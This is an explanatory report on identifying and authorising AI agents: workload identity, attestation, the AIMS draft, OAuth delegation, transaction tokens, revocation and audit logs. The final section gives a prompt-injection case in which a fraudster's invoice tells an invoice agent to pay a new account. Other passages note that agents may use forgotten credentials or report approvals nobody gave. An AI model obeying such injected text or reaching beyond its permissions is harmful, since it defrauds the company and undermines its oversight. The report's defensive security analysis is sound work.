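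The case for hardware attestation is stronger when the people who rely on the agent don't control its machine. A company that rents servers may want to keep the cloud operator's staff away from its payment keys, and its bank may want evidence that an audited version of the agent is making the requests. An up-to-date TEE can do both, although the 2026 attacks show that a determined operator may still defeat it.

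Hardware attestation is weakest when the machine's owner has physical access and a reason to cheat. If a supplier runs a negotiating agent on its own server and promises that the agent will keep a buyer's highest acceptable price secret, the buyer shouldn't rely on a report from that server's trusted execution environment (TEE). Both sides would be safer running the agent on a machine that neither can physically access.

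## What exactly is identified when an AI agent is identified?

SPIRE, a cloud platform and a security chip can all verify the invoice agent's identity, but each verifies something different. SPIRE names any process that matches an operator's entry, Google names a deployment, and a hardware report describes the files that a program started with. A SPIFFE certificate doesn't specify which language model the agent uses or which clerk asked for the payment. The company therefore has to decide what the name "invoice agent" refers to before the payment service relies on it.

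### Five candidates and four hard cases

The name could refer to the running instance, meaning one copy of the agent from start to stop. It could refer to the program version (the code, settings and prompt), to the language model, to the operator that runs the agent, or to the user whose request it is carrying out. These usually coincide in a small test, but they come apart when something changes:

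| What the name stands for | The company switches to a new model | A thousand copies run | The agent starts a helper | A contractor takes over running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | New name after a restart | A thousand names | New name | New names |
| Program version | Same name, unless the version includes the model | One name | Same name if the helper runs the same code | Same name |
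| Model | New name | One name, shared with unrelated agents | Same name if the helper uses the same model | Same name |
| Operator | Same name | One name | Same name | New name |
| User | Same name | One name per user | Same name | Same name |

Suppose the company moves the invoice agent to a newer model and changes nothing else. The agent keeps its SPIFFE ID and all its permissions. The new model may read invoices better, or it may mistake a payment reminder for a second bill and pay it. The company could force a review by renaming the agent with each new model, but then every service would have to update its permissions. Keeping the agent's name and recording the model version beside it is more practical. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the NCCoE, the cybersecurity centre of the US standards agency NIST, asks which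 metadata is essential for an AI agent.

Suppose a thousand copies of an agent are running and one of them pays an invoice twice. The copies can share one name for permissions because they all have the same job, but an investigator needs to know which copy made the second payment. OAuth has a similar ambiguity. An application registers with an OAuth server under a client identifier. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that two IETF working groups discussed these identifiers at a joint session in San Francisco. Flanagan thinks people have not always been precise about whether they mean a piece of software or one instance of it.

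Helper agents are harder to identify because an agent may not correspond to a process. The invoice agent might start a second agent to compare a delivery note with an order. If the helper is another loop inside the same program, the kernel has only one process to identify, and the helper can use every permission that the invoice agent has, including the permission to pay. If the helper runs in its own container under its own service account, it can have a separate name and only the right to read orders. The payment service can distinguish the two agents only in the second arrangement, although both arrangements might look the same in a diagram of the agents.

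Finally, suppose the company hands its accounts department to a contractor, who runs an identical copy of the agent on the contractor's own servers. The code, prompt and model are unchanged, so a fingerprint of the program would stay the same. But different people can now alter the agent and read its keys, so the payment service should treat it as a new agent until somebody has reviewed the contractor. A name in the contractor's trust domain would identify it as new.

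Which candidate matters therefore depends on the purpose. Flanagan gives several reasons for identifying agents, including liability, security and offering them more efficient ways to do business. To decide whether to allow a payment, the service needs to know which workload requested it. An auditor reconstructing the payment later also needs to know the instance and the user. A court deciding who should bear the loss will mostly care about the companies involved.

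### The case for treating an agent as a workload

AIMS, the Agent Identity Management System, builds on the workload's name. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how AIMS began, describes how each new proposal for agent identity seemed to start from first principles and reinvent token formats and credential lifecycles. OAuth and SPIFFE already handled much of this at large scale. The founders of AIMS concluded that the field had an "assembly gap", meaning the standards existed but nobody had explained how to fit them together for agents.

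Kasselman and colleagues accordingly define no new protocols. They describe how to apply or extend OAuth and the work of WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments), an IETF working group that develops ways for workloads to identify themselves across different systems. AIMS has nine components:

| Component | What it covers for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Its name, such as a SPIFFE ID |
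| Credentials | The certificate or token that ties the name to a key |
| Attestation | Evidence about its machine and program |
| Provisioning | Delivery and renewal of the credentials |
| Authentication | Proof to the payment service that the agent holds the credentials |
| Authorisation | The decision whether the agent may make this payment |
| Monitoring and remediation | A record of the payment, and a way to cut the agent off |
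| Policy | The rules for all the components above |
| Compliance | Checks that the system follows those rules |

The first seven components form a stack in which each depends on the ones before it, while policy and compliance apply to the whole stack.

*The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a summary by the security company SecureW2, notes that AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one WIMSE identifier, which may be a SPIFFE ID. If the invoice agent had two identifiers, an administrator who blocked one might leave the other working, and a search of the logs for either one would miss some of its payments. But the rule doesn't define what counts as one agent, so a company could comply by treating its thousand copies as one agent or as a thousand.

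AIMS also rejects static API keys and calls for credentials bound to a cryptographic key. NIST's August 27, 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, is equally critical of static keys. It adds that many agents exist only briefly, so their credentials and permissions should be just as short-lived.

Kasselman and colleagues, who wrote AIMS, know these standards well and have a commercial stake in them. They include employees of Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity, which sell identity, security or cloud services. A framework made of existing standards suits companies that have already implemented them.

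The first version appeared on March 2, 2026, and a revision followed in July. By September 9 the WIMSE group had adopted the draft, which now continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, but AIMS is not a standard, and any of these rules could still change.

### Where agents differ from ordinary programs

The main objection is that agents behave unlike other workloads. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that an agent can alternate between acting on its own and acting for a user. Every night the invoice agent pays whatever is due, under the company's general rules. If a clerk asks it to pay one urgent bill, the clerk's spending limit should apply, but a single certificate shows the same name in both cases.

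AIMS can answer that a name isn't meant to carry this information. The agent keeps one identifier, and an OAuth token shows whose authority it is using for a particular request. This works well as long as the two kinds of work stay separate. But if the clerk asks about one overdue bill and the agent finds three more, it is unclear whether the agent is still acting for the clerk when it pays those. The program around the model has to decide which authority to use, and the payment service can do little to check that decision.

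South and colleagues also discuss agents that operate a web browser or a computer screen directly, bypassing the permission checks that companies have built into their APIs. If the invoice agent logs in to a supplier's website with a clerk's password and clicks through the pages, the website identifies the user as the clerk. The agent may have a valid SPIFFE ID, but the website doesn't check it. According to SecureW2, AIMS includes HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing web requests, which would let a website recognise the agent. This works only if the operator makes the agent sign its requests and the website checks the signatures.

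Workload identity works best when the issuer controls the machine or can rely on a platform that does. AIMS allows credential exchanges, which help a company that rents a platform for its agent but not an online shop visited by a stranger's shopping agent. NIST notes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents, and may struggle to tell an agent from a human if the consumer has shared a password with the agent.

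Some complaints about standards are really about how few companies have implemented them. In comments to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) attributes the problem to users and agents expecting fine-grained answers from identity systems while much of that infrastructure is still maturing. IDPro's "assembly gap" is compatible with this, since a standard can exist for years before the services an agent needs support it.

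The workload view seems right about names. A payroll program and an invoice agent can hold the same kind of certificate, and nobody has shown that the agent needs a different kind. But the payroll program will do tomorrow what it did today, whereas NIST warns that agents follow broad instructions in unpredictable ways and may find and use forgotten credentials. A company would be drawing the wrong conclusion from AIMS if it treated an agent as no riskier than the payroll program because both have workload identities.

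### Tying the agent to an owner

The crudest way to connect an agent to its owner is to give it the owner's password. NIST reports that this has become common, and that nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. A company may also lack a central list of the agents running under users' own accounts on their laptops.

Most proposals therefore give the agent its own identity and link it to somebody responsible. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026), a Huawei draft, also uses WIMSE to establish independent identities for agents. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, argues that every action should be traceable to the verified human or organisation that authorised it, because otherwise a log shows what happened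 but not who is accountable.

Several organisations are working on this link. They include GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, and FIDO, the alliance behind passkeys, according to McConvey (2026) in *Agents are going rogue*. They are developing ways to verify agents or have a human approve their actions. FIDO is looking at giving an agent its own authenticator, a means of logging in that is separate from the user's but bound to the user's identity. NIST says this is still in its early phases, and expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is as easy.

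The owner isn't always obvious. If a contractor runs the invoice agent for the company and a clerk asks it to pay a bill, all three have some responsibility. When the agent starts on a schedule, no user is involved, and the person who set up the schedule may have left. Persona's wording allows for an organisation in place of a person, which helps in that case.

AIMS can accommodate an owner without including the owner's name in the agent's identifier. The certificate identifies the workload, a token identifies the user for one request, and the company's records show which team is responsible for the agent. Microsoft's Entra already keeps such a record by listing a sponsor for each agent. Keeping ownership in separate records means the agent doesn't need a new identity when an employee changes jobs. However, an outsider has to trust the company to keep the records and to produce them when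 something goes wrong.

### Names without a central issuer

A SPIFFE ID is useful only to services that trust the issuing domain. This limits agents that deal with unfamiliar parties, and some people would prefer decentralised identifiers, or DIDs. A DID is a name that leads to a document containing public keys, so whoever holds a matching private key can prove control of the name.

In one version, the owner publishes the document on an ordinary website. If the company did this for its invoice agent, a new supplier's system could look up the document and check the agent's signature without any prior arrangement. An author writing as astral100 (2026) urged NIST to add DIDs to its project, while agreeing that enterprise standards such as SPIFFE meet a real need. astral100 cites the AT Protocol, on which the social network Bluesky runs, as a working example of agent identity in an open network.

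An account on the AT Protocol keeps its DID when it moves to a different host. This helps an agent that has built up a good record with many services, because it would otherwise have to start again as an unknown when it moved to another company's systems. In the contractor example, it could be a drawback, because the payment service would receive the familiar name and a valid signature and might not detect that different people now control the agent.

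DIDs don't remove the first-secret problem either. Something still has to ensure that only the genuine invoice agent can use its DID's private key. A SPIRE helper or a security chip could do that, but the company would then still depend on the mechanisms AIMS describes. A DID also doesn't show that its holder is honest, or even that a real company is behind it, because a fraudster can create as many DIDs as they like.

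The two approaches could work together, with attestation inside the company and a DID for outsiders. AIMS requires exactly one WIMSE identifier, but that doesn't obviously rule out an additional identifier of another kind. A representative of Hushmesh, a company that promotes its own alternative, raised a deeper objection in a comment under NIST's August post, arguing that accepting another company's agent means trusting everything behind it, as with SPIFFE federation, and that these dependencies accumulate when agents from several companies work together. A DID alone wouldn't change that, because it doesn't show who can access the private key.

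### What an agent's name reveals about its user

The invoice agent works for a whole department, so a supplier learns little about any one clerk from its name. But a personal agent may have only one user, in which case its name effectively identifies that person. Flanagan worries that services could use such identifiers to connect what a person does in different places, much as advertisers already track people across websites.

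Agents could make this tracking more revealing, because people tell them what they want and why. Flanagan contrasts a person who visits several airline websites with one who asks an agent for a flight. The request might specify a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a set amount, and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of that information, but somebody might be able to combine these details if the system passes along the user's intentions so that each service can check the agent's authority.

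Requiring each agent to have one stable identifier could worsen privacy for people who use personal agents, since two shops that see the same identifier can compare their records. The agent could instead show each service a different identifier, as some login systems already do for people. Services could also check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, which Flanagan notes is possible. A travel site, for example, needs to know that the agent may spend up to $400 and that the payment will go through, but it may not need to know whose trip it is.

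Both remedies conflict with the demand that every action be traceable to a verified person. A company that operates personal agents could record which user each agent belongs to and disclose this only in a dispute. The shops would then learn less, but the operator would have a record of everything its customers asked their agents to do.

### NIST's project

NIST is trying to turn these arguments into practical advice. In its concept paper, open for comment from February 5 to April 2, 2026, the agency asked how AI agents differ from other software agents, how a company might identify them and which standards it could use. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

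The August post draws on those responses and takes a position close to that of AIMS. It describes SPIFFE and OAuth as a critical starting point, and WIMSE as one of the newer efforts that add to them. It also stresses that where an agent runs greatly affects how anyone can identify it. Many people expect cloud platforms to offer stronger protection, including hardware attestation, but NIST expects people to keep running agents on their own computers. It suggests confining those agents to a hardened program or a sandbox.

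In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and three co-authors (2026), continued the series, moving from common mistakes to the principles of sound design. By then the NCCoE was planning a demonstration project, which Galluzzo said in November would aim to show how to identify, authenticate and authorise AI agents.

The centre has also published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The title uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NIST now accepts comments on a rolling basis instead of setting a fixed deadline.

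The planned work may leave out the hardest cases. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's reading of the concept paper, says the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. The project could help the company manage its own invoice agent, but not decide whether to deal with an unfamiliar agent that claims to represent a supplier.

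## How does an identified agent receive, pass on and lose authority?

Verifying the invoice agent's SPIFFE ID establishes which program is calling the payment service. The service must also check what the agent may do and on whose behalf. Companies usually handle this with OAuth, the framework behind the tokens that attackers stole from Klue and Drift.

### Who asks, who approves, who issues and who checks

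OAuth separates four roles:

| Role | What it does | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Asks for access | The invoice agent |
| Resource owner | Approves the request | The clerk, or the company for the agent's own work |
| Authorisation server | Issues a token | The company's login service |
| Resource server | Checks the token and does the work | The payment service |

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues relies on OAuth for authorisation. When a clerk gives the agent access, it recommends this procedure:

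1. The agent sends the clerk's browser to the authorisation server with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The clerk logs in there, preferably with a passkey, and approves the request.
3. The server sends the browser back to the agent with a short code.
4. The agent sends the code directly to the server and authenticates with its own credential, such as its SVID.
5. The server issues an access token, which the agent can present to the payment service.

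Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the agent's credential. AIMS rules out a stored, long-lived client secret for step 4.

The permissions in a token are called its scope, for example `payments:create`. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, so something has to translate "pay the urgent bill from the printer" into a scope before the agent can request it. AIMS leaves this translation to a planning step but doesn't specify how it should work. If the language model does the planning, the agent may request a far broader scope than the task needs, and only the clerk or the authorisation server's rules can catch the mistake.

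### Acting alone, acting for a user and impersonating one

For its nightly payments, the agent authenticates to the authorisation server and gets a token in its own name, with permissions that the company has given to the agent itself.

When a clerk asks an agent to pay a bill, the token the agent presents to the payment service should name both the clerk and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this delegation. It contrasts delegation with impersonation, where the token names only the clerk, so the payment service can't tell the agent from the clerk.

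| Arrangement | Whom the token names | What the payment log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for itself | The agent | The agent paid the bill |
| Delegation | The clerk and the agent | The agent paid the bill for the clerk |
| Impersonation | The clerk | The clerk paid the bill |

Impersonation is convenient because a service built for human users needs no changes to accept the token. But if the agent pays a bill twice, the clerk appears to have done it. South and colleagues argue that delegation should replace impersonation for agents. The token exchange standard allows both, and a developer can end up with impersonation by accident, because a program that submits the clerk's token without one for itself can't get a delegated token in return.

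### One payment from request to check

Suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay $840 for order 4471. The agent already has a token from the clerk that covers invoices, orders and payments. If it sent this token to the payment service, anyone who stole it there could also use it to read orders. The agent therefore exchanges it for a narrower one:

1. The agent authenticates to the authorisation server with its SVID.
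2. It submits the clerk's token as the "subject token" and a token naming itself as the "actor token".
3. It asks for a token that works only at the payment service and only for creating payments.
4. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this clerk. The clerk's token can include a field, `may_act`, that names the agent.
5. The server issues the new token, and the agent presents it to the payment service.

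The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `login.example.com` | The server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `clerk-27` | The user |
| `act.sub` | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent` | The agent |
| `aud` | `payments-api` | The recipient |
| `scope` | `payments:create` | What the agent may do |
| `exp` | 10:05 | When the token stops working |

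The payment service checks the signature, the recipient and the expiry time, and then applies its own rules. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from an industry group, uses a very similar invoice agent as an example. Its sample rule allows a payment if the actor is the invoice agent, the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The token supplies only some of this information. The amount comes from the request, and the supplier list should come from the company's own records.

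The server should authenticate whoever requests a token exchange. Otherwise, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others. Requests can also be broader than intended. If the agent asks for "read" and "create" at both the order database and the payment service, it is requesting both permissions at each, including permission to create orders.

The exchange doesn't cancel the clerk's original token, so a thief on the agent's machine could steal that token instead of the new one. In the demonstration in Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), a proxy in front of the agent service performs the exchange, and the service receives only the new token.

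Designers don't yet agree on which token fields should identify the user and the agent. Jones and colleagues and the Coalition for Secure AI put the user in `sub` and the agent in `act`. AIMS also puts the user in `sub`, but it identifies the agent in `client_id`. Red Hat reverses the usual order by putting the agent in `sub` and the user in `act`. A service that followed the standard would read such a token as the user acting for the agent, and might apply the wrong limits. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format because existing specifications don't define one. Developers within a company can agree on a format themselves, but two companies that connect their agents first have to notice that their formats differ.

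### Why both sets of permissions should apply

When the agent acts for a user, the payment service should normally allow only what both of them may do. Red Hat calls this permission intersection: an agent can reduce a user's permissions but never expand them. With some invented limits, it works like this:

| Action | Clerk | Director | Agent | Agent for the clerk | Agent for the director |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
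| Read purchase orders | Own department | All | All | Own department | All |
| Pay an approved invoice | Up to $1,000 | Up to $50,000 | Up to $5,000 | Up to $1,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Change a supplier's bank account | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The service checks both the agent's permissions and the user's. If it checked only the agent's, the clerk could pay a $5,000 bill by asking the agent to do it, and if it checked only the user's, an agent working for the finance director could change a supplier's bank account. The token's scope can further limit what the agent is allowed to do.

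In Red Hat's demonstration, an agent's name gives it no permissions. An agent called `summarizer-everything` would have access to nothing until an administrator wrote a rule for it. Administrators can narrow an agent's permissions by changing its rule, without redeploying the agent.

A strict intersection doesn't suit every agent. If clerks may send money only through the agent, they have no payment permission of their own to intersect with the agent's. The Coalition's sample rule suggests a solution, because it gives permission to the combination of an invoice agent and an accounts analyst, so neither would need it alone. But the company then relies on the agent to check the purchase order, so the payment service should repeat that check if it can.

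Permissions are harder to set for an agent that serves several people at once. If the clerk and the director share a chat channel with the agent, the clerk can also see its answer to the director. South and colleagues found no widely used protocol for such agents. They recommend keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output, which could leave it with very few permissions in a large channel.

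### Fixing the amount with transaction tokens

The token in the example lets the agent create payments but doesn't specify an amount. Inside the payment service, one program may receive the request, another check it for fraud and a third instruct the bank. If they pass the token along and one of them writes it to a log file, an attacker who finds it could order a different payment.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a way to avoid this. The program that receives the request exchanges the access token for a transaction token, which contains the details that must stay the same:

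| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | `9705-4471` | A unique number for this transaction |
| `sub` | `clerk-27` | The user |
| `req_wl` | `payments-gateway` | The program that requested the token |
| `aud` | `prod.example.com` | The trust domain where the token works |
| `tctx` | Pay $840 to account 1182 for order 4471 | Details that nobody may change |

The other programs take the amount and the account from the signed token. If an attacker changes either, the signature no longer matches. The token lasts minutes at most (six in the draft's example), and nobody can use it outside the trust domain or as an ordinary access token.

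A transaction token protects the amount only after a server signs the token. If the agent asked for $8,400 instead of $840, every program would process the larger sum. To prevent replay, the program that instructs the bank should also reject any transaction number it has already received.

Scheduled payments start inside the company, so there is no access token to exchange. The draft instead lets a program present a token it signed itself or an unsigned description of the user. The service that issues transaction tokens must decide which programs may do this, because a program with too few restrictions could start payments in anyone's name.

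The IETF's OAuth group has reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it for approval in December 2026. A separate IETF proposal, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), would add fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it.

### Access across organisations

The company's authorisation server can't issue tokens for its bank's payment gateway, which accepts only tokens from the bank's own server. AIMS recommends a two-step exchange. The agent first gives its current token to the company's server and gets a signed grant addressed to the bank's server. It then presents the grant to the bank's server, which checks the signature, applies the bank's rules and issues a token for the gateway.

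The two organisations have to arrange this beforehand, because the bank must know the company's signing key and decide what a clerk there may do. A simpler version works when every service trusts the same login provider, as often happens with office software. The agent can then use proof of the clerk's existing login, so the clerk doesn't have to log in again at each service.

A company that rents agents from a platform may have hundreds of them, and registering each one at every outside service would be tedious. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft from an Anthropic employee, proposes that the platform sign a grant for each agent, using a separate issuer for each customer. Each outside service sets up trust in the customer's issuer once. As on Google's Agent Runtime, a replacement agent gets a new identifier and doesn't inherit the old agent's access.

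### Approval by a person

Suppose the finance director must approve any payment above $5,000. The simplest arrangement is an "Approve" button in the agent's chat window. But the agent's program draws the button and reports the click, so the payment service has only the agent's report as evidence that the director pressed it. A faulty or compromised agent could report an approval that nobody gave, or use a genuine one for a different payment.

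AIMS therefore says that a click in the agent's interface isn't an authorisation. The agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorisation server, which other services can verify. One way to do this is Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA:

1. The agent asks the authorisation server for permission to make the payment.
2. The server sends a notification to the director's phone.
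3. The director approves or refuses in an app that the agent doesn't control.
4. If the director approves, the server gives the agent a token.

The agent can do other work while it waits for the result. According to South and colleagues, it can check with the server periodically, or the server can notify it.

The request can include a message that explains the payment to the director, but the agent writes this message, so a manipulated agent could describe a small payment and then make a large one. It would be safer for the server to show the director the amount and account from a structured request and put the same details in the token. The Coalition recommends OAuth's format for such requests, Rich Authorization Requests. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, and that this may need further design work.

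Asking a person for approval too often makes the approval less useful. South and colleagues give the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds. Nobody can review that many requests, and people who receive them start to approve without reading. The company could instead set a policy in advance that lets the agent pay approved suppliers up to a limit and has it contact the director only about larger or unusual payments.

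Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South and colleagues also describe, records a user's approvals in signed documents that a shop or bank can check later. The user signs one document for the general instruction and another for the particular purchase. For purchases the user has approved in advance, the agent can create the second document itself, but only if the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the first.

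### When one agent hands work to another

The invoice agent might ask a fraud-checking agent to examine an unusual bill, and that agent might need to read the original order. If the fraud-checking agent exchanges the token it received for one that works at the order database, the new token can record the whole chain:

```
"sub": "clerk-27",
"act": {
  "sub": "fraud-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
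}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the request, and nested ones identify earlier agents. Under the standard, the order database may base its decision only on the current agent and the token's main fields, such as the user and the scope. It therefore can't refuse a request just because an untrusted agent handled the task earlier.

The authorisation server has more control because it issues every token in the chain. The Coalition advises organisations to narrow the scope at each step and to limit how many times agents can pass on a task. The server can enforce both limits by refusing a token exchange. In this example, the server would let the fraud-checking agent read orders but not make payments.

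The drawback is that every agent needs to reach a server that trusts it. Some token formats, including Macaroons and Biscuits, avoid this by letting the holder narrow a token's permissions without contacting the issuer. Suppose the invoice agent's token covers orders and payments. The agent can add a signed restriction, "orders only, for the next five minutes", and pass the result on. The fraud-checking agent can add further restrictions but can't remove that one.

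### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, builds a full protocol for agents on top of Biscuits. A token for a chain of agents consists of blocks, and each agent adds one when it passes on the task:

| Block | Who signs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person or system that starts the task | Orders and payments, up to $500, at most three delegations, 30 minutes |
| Delegation | The invoice agent | To the fraud-checking agent: orders only, $0, "check unusual bill" |
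| Completion (optional) | The fraud-checking agent | A hash of the result and the cost of the work |

The service at the end of the chain checks all the signatures and applies the restrictions in every block. An agent can't gain permissions by adding a block, because the earlier restrictions still apply. Each delegation must include a reason. When there is no further delegation, AIP uses an ordinary signed JWT instead.

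A short-lived helper agent can use its own public key as its name. The parent agent creates a key pair for the helper and puts the public key in a delegation block, so nobody has to register the helper. The block shows that the parent gave the helper its authority, but SPIRE would be needed to check which program the helper runs.

The token also doesn't track how much has been spent, so two payments of $400 could both pass under its $500 limit unless the payment service keeps a running total.

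Prakash measured how much time and space the tokens take:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking a simple token | 0.05 ms in Rust, 0.19 ms in Python |
| Checking a token with five delegations | 0.75 ms in Rust, 0.45 ms in Python |
| Growth of the token with each delegation | 340–380 bytes |
| Extra time for a tool call on the same machine | About 0.2 ms |
| Extra time when one agent delegated to another, with real calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 ms out of 2,749 ms |

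These figures show that the cryptography is fast enough, though they come from a single computer with no real network, and the delegation test had only ten runs. Prakash didn't compare AIP with a working OAuth server, so the results don't show how much time AIP saves. For most agents the saving would hardly matter. Even a token exchange that took a tenth of a second would have added less than 4% to the delegation test's running time, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model.

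Prakash also reports that AIP rejected all 600 attacks, while ordinary signed tokens stopped 67%. The tests repeated six attacks 100 times each, so they are closer to six results than 600. Both systems stopped four of the attacks, such as using an expired token. Only AIP stopped the other two, which were exceeding the limit on delegations and leaving the reason blank. Ordinary tokens have no such limit or reason to check, so they were certain to fail those two tests. An authorisation server could enforce both rules during an exchange.

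AIP doesn't stop an agent from misusing its permissions, and someone who copies a token can use it until it expires. AIP's first version has no working system for revoking tokens and relies on them expiring in less than an hour.

### AIP's criticism of AIMS

In the March draft of IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), the authorisation section already covered OAuth, transaction tokens, access across organisations and human approval. Prakash dismisses AIMS partly because he mistakenly says this section reads "TODO Security". Those words were in a later section, on security considerations. By July the draft had replaced them with a short text that refers readers to the security advice in the standards it uses.

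Prakash is also too harsh in saying that a token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. Nested `act` fields can record it, but the authorisation server need not include them.

A more substantial criticism is that the July version of AIMS still has no way for an agent to narrow a token by itself, so every step depends on an authorisation server. Within one company this is probably an advantage, because the server can enforce limits and stop issuing tokens to a compromised agent. Offline narrowing makes more sense when agents belong to organisations that share no server, or must keep working when the server is unreachable.

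### Taking authority away

Suppose the agent gets a one-hour payment token on a clerk's behalf at 09:50, and the company dismisses the clerk at 10:00. The authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens, but the existing one may still work until 10:50. Cancelling the clerk's original token may not stop the agent's token from working, because the exchange standard creates no lasting link between the two.

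The payment service can detect a cancelled token sooner by checking it with the authorisation server, which OAuth calls introspection, but this adds a call to every payment. To save time, the service might store the result for 15 minutes, but it could then keep accepting a cancelled token for that long.

The server can also send a notice. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages for events such as a disabled account, a higher risk level or a suspected token theft. AIMS requires services that receive such a notice to stop using any cached tokens or decisions the notice invalidates "without undue delay", but it sets no specific time limit, and subscribing is optional. If the payment service doesn't subscribe, or the notice never arrives, only the expiry time protects the company.

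Revoking authority is harder when agents have passed it along a chain. South and colleagues call revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents narrow offline, because the issuer may not know who holds the later versions. They suggest limiting the number of times a token works. An agent that makes one payment a second could make 1,800 in half an hour, but a token that allows 20 payments would stop it after 20 seconds. Enforcing the limit requires a count of uses, which services must share if several accept the same token.

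When the company retires the agent, it should also delete the agent's identity and permissions. South and colleagues warn that if the company revokes only the agent's current tokens, the identity may keep its registration and access rights, which an attacker could use later.

### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a token lasts 60 minutes and a thief copies it at a random moment during that time. If the theft happens after *t* minutes, the thief has 60 − *t* minutes left. Since every value of *t* from 0 to 60 is equally likely, the average is:

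`average time left = 60 − 30 = 30 minutes`

There is a one-in-four chance that the thief has more than 45 minutes. With a five-minute token, the thief's average time falls to two and a half minutes.

This assumes that the agent uses each token until it expires. If the agent instead replaces its one-hour token halfway through, as SPIRE does with certificates, the token in use is always between 0 and 30 minutes old, so a thief who copies it has 45 minutes left on average. A thief who copies the token as the agent receives it has nearly the full hour, while a token found in last week's log has already expired.

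The calculation fails completely if the thief can keep requesting new tokens. A stolen refresh token may allow this, and so does control of the agent's machine, where the thief can use the agent's own SVID to authenticate. The thief then has access until somebody notices and cuts it off, plus whatever time remains on the last token:

`longest access = time until cut-off + lifetime of the last token`

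If the company takes ten days to notice the theft, the thief has up to 241 hours of access with one-hour tokens and just over 240 with five-minute tokens, so shortening token lifetimes makes almost no difference. The company would gain far more by detecting the theft sooner or limiting what each new token allows.

### What the logs must record

To let an investigator trace a payment, AIMS sets a minimum for what each record must contain:

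| Required information | Example |
|---|---|
| The authenticated agent | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent` |
| The user or system it acted for, if any | `clerk-27` |
| The service or tool | Payment service |
| The action and the decision | Pay $840 for order 4471, allowed |
| The time and a number linking related records | 10:02:14, request `9705` |
| Any security check or risk level that affected the decision | Machine check passed, low risk |
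| Any later withdrawal of access, and why | Token revoked at 10:20 after a duplicate payment |

The Coalition would also record the scope of the token and the version of the policy that allowed the payment. If somebody has changed the limit since then, an investigator would need the policy version to tell whether the payment service broke a rule or followed an old one.

AIMS's minimum list has no separate field for the running copy. If copies share a SPIFFE ID, the company should add one or make sure the request number can be traced to a particular copy. The Coalition recommends giving each running copy its own identity.

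AIMS requires logs that reveal tampering. It also advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself.

If the payment continues to the bank, the company and the bank each have only part of the record. A transaction token can't leave the company's trust domain, so the company has to send the bank a reference number by some other means, and both have to log it. Otherwise an investigator would have to match their records by time and amount, which could easily fail when the same bill has been sent twice.

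## Does a verified identity help when the agent is manipulated?

Suppose the company receives an invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier, with the correct order number (4471) and amount ($840). But a fraudster sent it and included a message to the agent, claiming that the supplier has changed banks and telling the agent to pay a new account. If the agent obeys, it asks the payment service to send $840 to the fraudster.

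The payment service sees a valid certificate for the invoice agent, and the invoice agent really did send the request. Nobody has stolen a key or replaced the program. Identity checks can't prevent this fraud, for three reasons that build on each other:

1. Attestation establishes which program is running and where.
2. Prompt injection changes what the program does without changing the program. The agent still runs the same code in the same container, with the same model and standing instructions. Only its input has changed, and reading new invoices is its job.
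3. The manipulated agent therefore passes every identity check that it passed before.

Stronger attestation wouldn't help against manipulation, because the evidence attestation already provides is true. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) describes a control system that relies on attested workload identity, but calls such identity "necessary and not sufficient" for a caller that decides its own actions. The company still needs to know which agent is calling so it can apply the right rules and cut the agent off when something goes wrong.

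### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

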